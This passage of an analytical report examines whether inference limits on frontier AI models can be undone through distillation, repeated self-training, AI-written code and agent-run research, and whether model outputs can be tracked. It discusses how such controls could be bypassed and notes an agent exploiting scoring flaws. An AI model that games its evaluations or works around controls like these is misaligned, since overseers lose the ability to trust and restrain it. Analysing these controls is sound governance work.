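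A stronger teacher doesn't always help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher, with 4 billion weights, produced a worse student than a teacher with 1.7 billion. The outcome depended on whether the teacher's scores separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports training runs that stalled while student and teacher were still far apart. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists other causes, including that teacher and student may reason in incompatible ways or divide text into different tokens.

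On-policy distillation can increase the inference that a student needs. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) describes students whose answers grow longer, with repeated self-corrections, and never finish. The paper argues that a simpler method is often better, in which the student writes all its practice answers once, before training begins. A company could then also generate and store the answers in advance.

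Very small students benefit less from self-distillation. It did no better than GRPO on Zhao and colleagues' smallest model, which had 1.7 billion weights, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights in Hübotter and colleagues' tests. A model that can't follow a solution gains little from seeing it. Zhao and colleagues expect the same at any size when the problems are too hard for the model to understand.

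A student model can also copy its teacher's style without acquiring its knowledge. In experiments in Snell's thesis, small models were trained to imitate ChatGPT, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But more imitation data didn't close the remaining gap with ChatGPT, and it sometimes made the models' factual knowledge worse. Starting from a larger pretrained model helped much more than adding data. A company that relied on human ratings to choose its training data could therefore overestimate how much a successor had learned.

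Even real gains may be confined to the tasks used in training. On a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. But the model had trained on those same problems, using half of the tests later used to grade it. Its average on four unrelated measures of knowledge, writing and following instructions fell from 43.5% to 42.4%.

Training can harm other skills much more than that, although a company may be able to repair the damage. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which raised the model's score on questions about them from 18% to 43% but cut its score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data gave scores of 36% and 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, then raised these to 41% and 83%.

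### From small models to frontier models

Apart from Llama-2-70B-chat, the students in these experiments had at most 14 billion weights, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Larger models may benefit more from self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with size across the Qwen3 family, and Zhao and colleagues saw a similar trend between 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. Both groups leave open whether the trend continues in frontier models.

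There are also reasons to expect smaller gains in frontier models. Alibaba used larger models to teach its small Qwen3 models, so some of the later gains may come from bringing out abilities that the small models had already partly learned. A frontier model has no larger model to learn from. It also reasons at length by default, and He and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B suggests that self-distillation can go badly wrong in such models.

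The experiments with a separate, stronger teacher are better evidence of how a weaker model catches up than of how the best model improves. They apply directly to a company that uses its strongest model to train a cheaper one for customers, and to outsiders who copy a competitor's model. Experiments with self-distillation and training on a model's own checked answers are more relevant to a successor to the best model. Their gains on mathematics ranged from about 2 points for Zhao and colleagues to about 9 for He and colleagues, whose average across six tests rose from 48.1% to 57.3%.

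Companies do use these methods in much larger models. Wang and colleagues report that Xiaomi used on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models into MiMo-V2-Flash, and that Z.ai used it in GLM-5 to recover skills lost between stages of training. In both cases, the skills came from existing models.

A company could directly measure how this training affects an inference limit by giving a frontier model and its successor the same new problems under several token limits. If the successor did better only under the loosest limits, training would have improved its long reasoning. If the successor, under a much tighter limit, matched the older model's best score, training would have moved the older model's gain from the extra tokens into the weights. The test would need to include problems the older model can't solve under any limit, because otherwise it could miss an increase in the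 successor's maximum capability.

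## Do the gains add up when the process is repeated?

One round of training on costly outputs raises what a model can do under an inference limit. Whether the limit eventually fails depends on the rounds that follow. In an invented example, the first round adds 10 points to a model's score and each later round adds 60% of the gain before it. The gains are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.16 and so on, and their total approaches

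10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25

The first five rounds add 23 of those 25 points. If each round added as much as the one before (a ratio of 1), the total would grow by 10 points per round without limit. At a ratio of 1.1, ten rounds would add 159 points.

Suppose the limit keeps the model 30 points short of a dangerous capability. At a ratio of 0.6, the model never reaches it. At 0.7, the total gain can approach about 33 points, and the model reaches the capability in the seventh round. After two rounds, the two cases differ by only one point, because the second gain is 6 points in one and 7 in the other. A benchmark could easily miss that difference.

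Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling, because the ratio of each gain to the previous one can change. If the rounds added 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 points and so on, with each gain equal to 10 divided by the round number, the total would eventually pass any level, though the first 100 rounds would add only about 52 points.

### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest success over many rounds is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. Ord's Forethought essay explains how it worked. A neural network looked at the board and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. On its own, the network played by something like intuition. A search procedure could improve on this by calling the network thousands of times to explore moves and replies. Training then repeated three steps:

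1. Two copies of the network, both using search, played 25,000 games against each other.
2. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimates of the winner towards the actual results.
3. The improved network guided the search in the next batch of games.

Within 36 hours the program with search was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The longest run lasted 40 days and 29 million games. At 25,000 games per round, that is about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes. The program finished with a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

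Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. It had started from random play, so a rule against searching during matches would not have kept it weak. But after 40 days of training, search still added 2,130 rating points. By the standard rating formula, a lead of *D* points means 10^(*D*/400) wins for every loss, or about 211,000 here, though the formula is unreliable over so large a gap. The final network without search was also weaker than AlphaGo Lee with search.

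Progress stopped when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search, even though the search was still finding better moves than the network did alone. A larger network might have learned more from the search, which would fit Ord's worry that each new language model might have to be much larger.

Go also suits this process unusually well. The rules determine who won, without error and with almost no computation. The program can simulate any line of play exactly, so looking further ahead reliably leads to better moves. Its opponent is always as strong as it is, so it never runs out of games at the right level of difficulty. An AI doing research has none of these advantages. An experiment can take weeks and give an ambiguous result, and nothing automatically supplies the next question that is slightly too hard.

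Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same cycle in 2017 and called it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied a simpler version, STaR, to language models. Their model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and they trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer. When it got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Then they repeated the process with the improved model. STaR used known answers in place of search, so the model could learn only from questions that somebody had already answered.

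### More ability or more reliability?

Most repeated self-improvement in language models now happens through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an answer key or test suite scores each attempt. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If RLVR only adds reliability, repeating it must eventually stop producing gains.

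The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability *p*, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Pass@1 measures how often the model succeeds at the first attempt, and pass@256 roughly measures what it can reach at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this training. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the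 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The coding results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of six problems. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

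Even on this reading, training can undo much of an inference limit's effect. A model that learned to solve in one attempt everything it used to solve in 256 would need 256 times less inference, which by Ord's rule is equivalent to about 1.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining. The gains would then stop, because training would have nothing more to concentrate. Methods in 2025 were far from that point. Yue and colleagues found that all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's success rate in one attempt and the base model's in 256.

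With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces performed well above its base model at every number of attempts. But a company's best model has no stronger model to learn from, so training it on its own checked answers is closer to reinforcement learning than to distillation.

Some later work supports Yue and colleagues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its test "decisive", but the test cost about three dollars and covered one model, Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the loss of breadth could come from a single problem.

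The best reply is that average pass@k can fall even when a model has gained new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which may leave it unable to solve other problems. Most of the effort in standard training goes into problems the model can already solve in a few attempts.

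Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early on, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. They then trained only on problems where all eight practice attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Reinforcement learning that only compares attempts with each other gets no signal from such problems. Their version scored every wrong answer −1, so it could at least steer the model away from its failures.

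But "unsolvable" here means zero successes in 256 tries. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so some of the apparently new abilities may have already existed but rarely shown up.

The distinction is even harder to maintain for problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small sub-tasks it can already do, and that the model then combines them into solutions the base model never produced. To see how this could happen, suppose a problem has 20 independent steps and the model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem in 12% of single attempts. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can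 now solve a problem that was practically out of reach before.

This would also let gains continue over several rounds, because a solution learned in one round becomes a dependable step in the next. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a tentative consensus that training sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. It also describes researchers who argue that longer training on unfamiliar tasks can extend that edge. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

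If they are right, the ratio in the opening example depends partly on the supply of problems. Each round needs new problems that the improved model can only just solve, and a way to check the answers. Self-play provides these in Go, but in programming a company has to build them or have a model do it.

### Where repeated training has stalled

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same set of mathematics problems. For the first five passes, the model improved on both the training problems and new ones. After that, its success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%. Problems the model already solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64% of the training effort.

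On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A company that continued this way would have barely improved first-attempt accuracy, and repeated sampling would have solved fewer problems in the next round.

He et al. ran into a different obstacle with SD-Zero, the method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that knows whether an answer was right. They kept the teacher frozen, and accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems levelled off after about 400 training steps, which they blamed on the teacher being outdated. When they replaced it with the improved student and continued training, accuracy rose by at least another 3 percentage points and was still rising when they stopped.

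The teacher still had an advantage after the first round. He and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy improved when it revised an answer after learning whether it was correct. The original model gained 1.1 points from revising, the model trained on revisions gained 5.0, and the model after self-distillation gained 5.3. The example of a fixed limit earlier in this report assumed that extra inference would keep adding the same amount after each round. That assumption roughly held in this test, which covered one round in a 4-billion-weight model with an answer key.

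These results don't give a reliable ratio between successive gains. On the same mathematics set, the original model scored 55.8%, rising to 59.8% after training on revisions and 60.4% after the first self-distillation. If the later 3-point gain is comparable, the gains were 4.0, 0.6 and at least 3 points. Answers also became much shorter with the first self-distillation, so accuracy alone understates the improvement. A company that stopped after the 0.6-point gain would have missed the later improvement from updating the teacher.

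### Model collapse

Repeating the process can also make a model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one generated. The models' output gradually resembled the original data less and less, an effect known as model collapse.

It starts with rare material. Suppose one document in 1,000 covers an unusual topic, and a company trains the next model on 1,000 documents sampled from the current one. The chance that none of them covers the topic is

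0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If a model's outputs leave out a topic, the next model trained on them may never write about it, and later models trained only on that model's outputs can't recover it. Each model also makes small errors, which its successor learns as if they were facts. Unusual cases disappear first, and over more rounds the outputs shrink to a narrow range that barely resembles the original data.

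The usual reply is that companies don't throw away their human-written data. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data in each round made the damage much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with adding the new outputs to everything collected before. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times the error of the first. With accumulation, the error after *n* rounds is the original error multiplied by

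1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n*²

which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds about 1.64. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less.

Keeping the old data prevents collapse but doesn't improve the model. In that calculation, the error still rises a little. To improve, the model needs new information, and a verifier can provide some by rejecting wrong outputs. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in tests on matrix calculations and news summaries.

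However, a verifier can't bring back correct answers that the model has stopped producing. Yue and colleagues' models were trained with reliable answer keys and still lost breadth. A company can work around this by also sampling from its earlier models or by starting each round from the original base model. Collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect an inference limit to hold. It is a danger when training is careless, and a bigger one in subjects where nobody can check the outputs.

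### What the frontier models' scores reveal

Experiments on small models can't show how far the gains go at the frontier. In December 2026, Kaplan released figures that help answer this, while arguing against relying on pretraining loss alone. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists them. Their capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

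| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's losses aren't comparable with Anthropic's. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite a clearly lower loss. The scores look sound, since o1 has 142.7 and o3 has 147.1 on Epoch AI's own index.

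A gain of 22 points is large. Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year, so they would need more than three and a half years to gain as much. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the rise from GPT-4o to o3.

The gains in the table are weak evidence of whether improvements shrink or grow with repetition, because nobody outside the companies knows how many rounds of training separate these models, or whether each one learned from the outputs of the last. gwern guessed that o3 trained on o1's solutions, but these figures can't confirm it. The ratios of successive gains also differ widely between the two series. From GPT-4o to o1 the score rose by 15.5 points, and from o1 to o3 by 6.5, a ratio of about 0.4. If that ratio held, the total gain would approach 27 points. The Sonnet models gained 2.9 and then 7.6, a ratio of 2.6, which would mean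 explosive growth if it continued.

The scores also don't separate the gains due to better weights from those due to longer reasoning. GPT-4o answers without the long reasoning traces that o1 and o3 write. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made the largest jump among the Sonnet models, was the first Claude that could reason at length before answering. An inference limit would take away some of those gains, but the scores don't show how much. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration, but tested OpenAI's models in their publicly available form.

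OpenAI's longer record suggests that gains after pretraining can continue for some time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI made almost three years of progress using pretrained models of roughly the same quality. However, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period, which could distort the comparison, and it measured loss on only a small amount of text. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

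Pachocki's view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' findings. He thinks the other methods AI companies use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. This is compatible with almost three years of gains from similar pretrained models, provided those models contained a lot of intelligence that nobody had yet learned to use.

Loss is no longer nearly level, which makes newer models harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Training data written or selected by earlier models could cause this, but so could larger training runs or better algorithms. According to 机器之心, capability scores haven't accelerated nearly as much.

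Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear how far post-training depends on better pretrained models. The answer would affect how long an inference limit holds. If post-training can keep improving the same pretrained model, a company might complete a round in weeks. If the gains run out on each pretrained model, they would resume only with the next pretraining run, and the limit would hold for longer between rounds.

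## How much capability passes on through AI-written code and research?

An earlier model's code, graders and data filters can make its successor more capable even if none of its text goes into the training data. In distillation, a student has to learn from its teacher's outputs, and it may learn only part of what they contain or lose other skills. A faster training routine avoids this problem. It saves about the same share of computing whichever model the company trains with it, even one far more capable than the model that wrote the routine, and the saving lasts until a better routine replaces it. But changes that improve training are rarer than good training examples, and a company has to run experiments to find out which work.

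### From one search to a lasting saving

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early case with published savings. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that searches for better programs by prompting two language models with earlier attempts. Gemini Flash proposes many changes quickly, and the more powerful Gemini Pro proposes deeper ones. Automatic evaluators run and score each new program, and the best programs go into later prompts. The method works only where a computer can score the result.

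One search found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's architecture. This made the kernel, the small routine that does the multiplication on the chips, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, while experts used to need weeks. Gemini models had proposed the code, so they were helping to train later versions of Gemini.

The effect on the whole run was small because the kernel was a small part of it. A routine that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its previous time. If saving 19% of the kernel's time saves 1% of the whole run, the kernel took up about 5% of the run, so even reducing its time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

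A single saving of this size hardly affects an inference limit. Under a hundredfold limit, a successor needs gains worth about 25 times the pretraining compute to match what its predecessor could do without the limit. That would take about 320 savings of 1%, multiplied together. But a company with thousands of agents can look for many at once. Another AlphaEvolve program schedules jobs in Google's data centres. By May 2025 it had been running for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing.

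A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of Google's infrastructure. Google regularly uses it to design its next AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for managing a cache, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the model's quality also improved. On Ord's scale, doubling training speed is worth 0.3, about 70 times as much as the 1% saving on Gemini, though Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement. Google DeepMind gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so it is unclear whether savings at the frontier have grown.

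Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that makes it easier to compare models over time. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speedup.

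### Agents that look for better training methods

Agents can also search for new training methods. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that tests hundreds of model-generated ideas in parallel and uses the results to guide the next ones. It found a pretraining recipe that took 19.7 minutes and beat the baseline from nanoGPT, a small open training program. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents each work on a different part of the recipe and share a record of what they have tried. Nobody intervenes during the search, and a separate evaluator measures the results.

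*Athanor* (2026) separates this kind of research from distillation especially clearly. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, try to improve the open model Qwen3-4B-Base. They may use public data but can't call a teacher model, and people give them no research advice. Any improvement must therefore come mainly from the agents' choices about data and training, rather than from copying a stronger model's answers.

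A recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Anthropic reports a project in which AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week closing roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

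An AI research system can also improve without retraining its model. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent called AIDE² rewrite its own code, which directs its language model. The agent tested each new version on AI research tasks and kept the changes that did best on evaluations it couldn't see. In eight days it found seven successive improvements, including a new search policy and better ways to compress and manage its growing record of the work. The gains carried over to tasks it hadn't used during the search. On a separate set of tasks, the agent's rate of exploiting flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although the search hadn't aimed for that.

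These results are relevant to whether gains repeat, because each of the seven versions helped to produce the next. They also show how a company could get more from a fixed inference limit without changing the weights. An agent that stores its findings more compactly has more of its token allowance left for new work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about research at a frontier company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*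 (2026) adds that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

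Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Brinsa notes that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would still be about 1.18 times the earlier one. If the current pace is only 1.4 times the earlier one, AI assistance would account for 0.32 of the extra 0.4. Other factors probably played a large role in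 late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much was due to AI.

Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking the 80% figure. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even full publication might not settle the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

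"AI assistance" can include code, experiments run by agents, synthetic data and graders, and a single percentage doesn't show how much each contributed. The benchmark scores also don't separate the effect of better weights from that of longer reasoning. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, within METR's baseline period, so the switch to reasoning can't by itself explain faster progress after October. Longer reasoning in later models could still explain some of it.

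Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging more complex work. METR's main finding, which he still considers significant, is that there is no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Even Anthropic had trouble estimating how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still found a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's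 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What lines of code leave out

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote so much of it. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Counting lines ignores the quality of the code. If a model writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100, the count triples but the program does the same job.

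The count also doesn't reflect where the code is used. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in requests between programs (API errors) by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The work was useful but probably did little for the next model's capability, whereas a ten-line change to a training algorithm could improve it a great deal.

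METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research (Kwa, 2026). Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried predicted that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

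Surveys of staff give higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one meaning of the claim, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy without any AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay calls a speedup of that size very unlikely. In informal polls in October, staff put their personal speedup at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

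Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

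Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, though Claude was also the judge.

### Why faster coding may not make research much faster

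Making one part of a process faster has less and less effect as the other parts come to dominate. In computing this is called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI speeds up half of the work, total output can at most double. Even if that half took no time, the other half would take as long as before.

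| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speedup if AI is 4 times faster | If AI is 8 times faster | If AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 5.9 | 20 |

This could reconcile the large speedups that staff report with METR's much smaller estimate. If AI made about 55% of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be twice as fast. The true share is unknown, but a researcher who codes much faster may still have to wait for a training run. Anthropic has met other bottlenecks. Human code review held staff up as they produced more code, and they now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

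One reply is that people can move to the slow part of the work. Suppose a company has ten researchers, five who write code and five who choose experiments and interpret the results. If AI takes over all the coding and the first five sit idle, output doesn't rise, because the other five are as busy as before. If the first five are equally good at the other work and join it, output doubles. Moving people therefore lets the company reach the limit set by Amdahl's law, but not exceed it.

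Anthropic makes a stronger assumption in its version of the reply. It says that setting the direction of research is a single-digit percentage of the work, and it expects people to spend most of their time on this while Claude does the rest. The maximum speedup is about 11-fold if direction-setting is 9% of the work, and 20-fold if it is 5%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the work depends on human judgement. Anthropic thinks that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart.

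The proportions can also change. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. When experiments take little human time, a company can run ten instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The extra experiments replace some of the judgement that is assumed to be fixed in the bottleneck argument.

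More experiments need more computing, though, and moving people to other work doesn't provide it. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Algorithmic progress includes ideas from people as well as from AI, so Kaplan's remarks don't show how much AI contributed. They do suggest that a company with a fixed supply of chips would gain most from agents that choose better experiments, since any additional experiments would soon have to wait for chips.

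The bottleneck argument also weakens the case for limiting the inference that research agents use. Suppose a limit cuts the AI's speedup in the table from eight times to four. If AI speeds up half of the work, the whole process slows by only 10%. If AI speeds up 95% of it, the same limit slows the process by about 41%. A limit on inference would therefore have the least effect while people and experiments are still the main constraints, and more effect as AI took over more of the work.

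### What a rule on training data would miss

A control that covers only training data would miss most of this route. A company could keep everything Claude wrote out of the successor's training text and still use Claude's kernels, graders, and any training recipes its agents had found. An AI-written filter is a borderline case, because the successor trains on human documents that the filter chose. A waiting period that bars a new model from capabilities research would cover all of these uses while it lasted. A permanent rule on code would need records of which model wrote the code the company merged.

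An inference limit could cover this route if it applied to research agents, but no published study has measured what share of the gains needed a high inference budget. The evidence is weak. AlphaEvolve gets much of its variety from a fast, efficient model, which suggests that many low-compute calls can do part of the work and that a cap on each call would have little effect. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project cost about $22.50 an hour. But both examples had automatic scoring, and research that is harder to score may need much longer reasoning.

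A company could test how much AI-written research depends on inference by giving the same agents the same research problem with their full inference budget, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it, while keeping the computing for experiments equal. It would then train a model with the best method from each group and compare the results. If the agents found nearly all of the improvements with a tenth of the inference, a moderate limit on inference would hardly slow the gains from AI-written research. The company would need to repeat the test over several rounds, because small differences could add up. Anthropic publishes measures of how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates its computing, but those totals don't link particular improvements to the inference that produced them.

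## Can model outputs be tracked and kept out of training?

A rule that keeps an earlier model's outputs out of a successor's training works only if someone can identify those outputs. The usual tool would be a provenance record, a log of which model produced an output, how much compute it used and where the company later used the result. A company can fairly easily log a reasoning trace on its own servers, but it can hardly track an idea that a researcher read in an output and tried months later.

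### Five kinds of output

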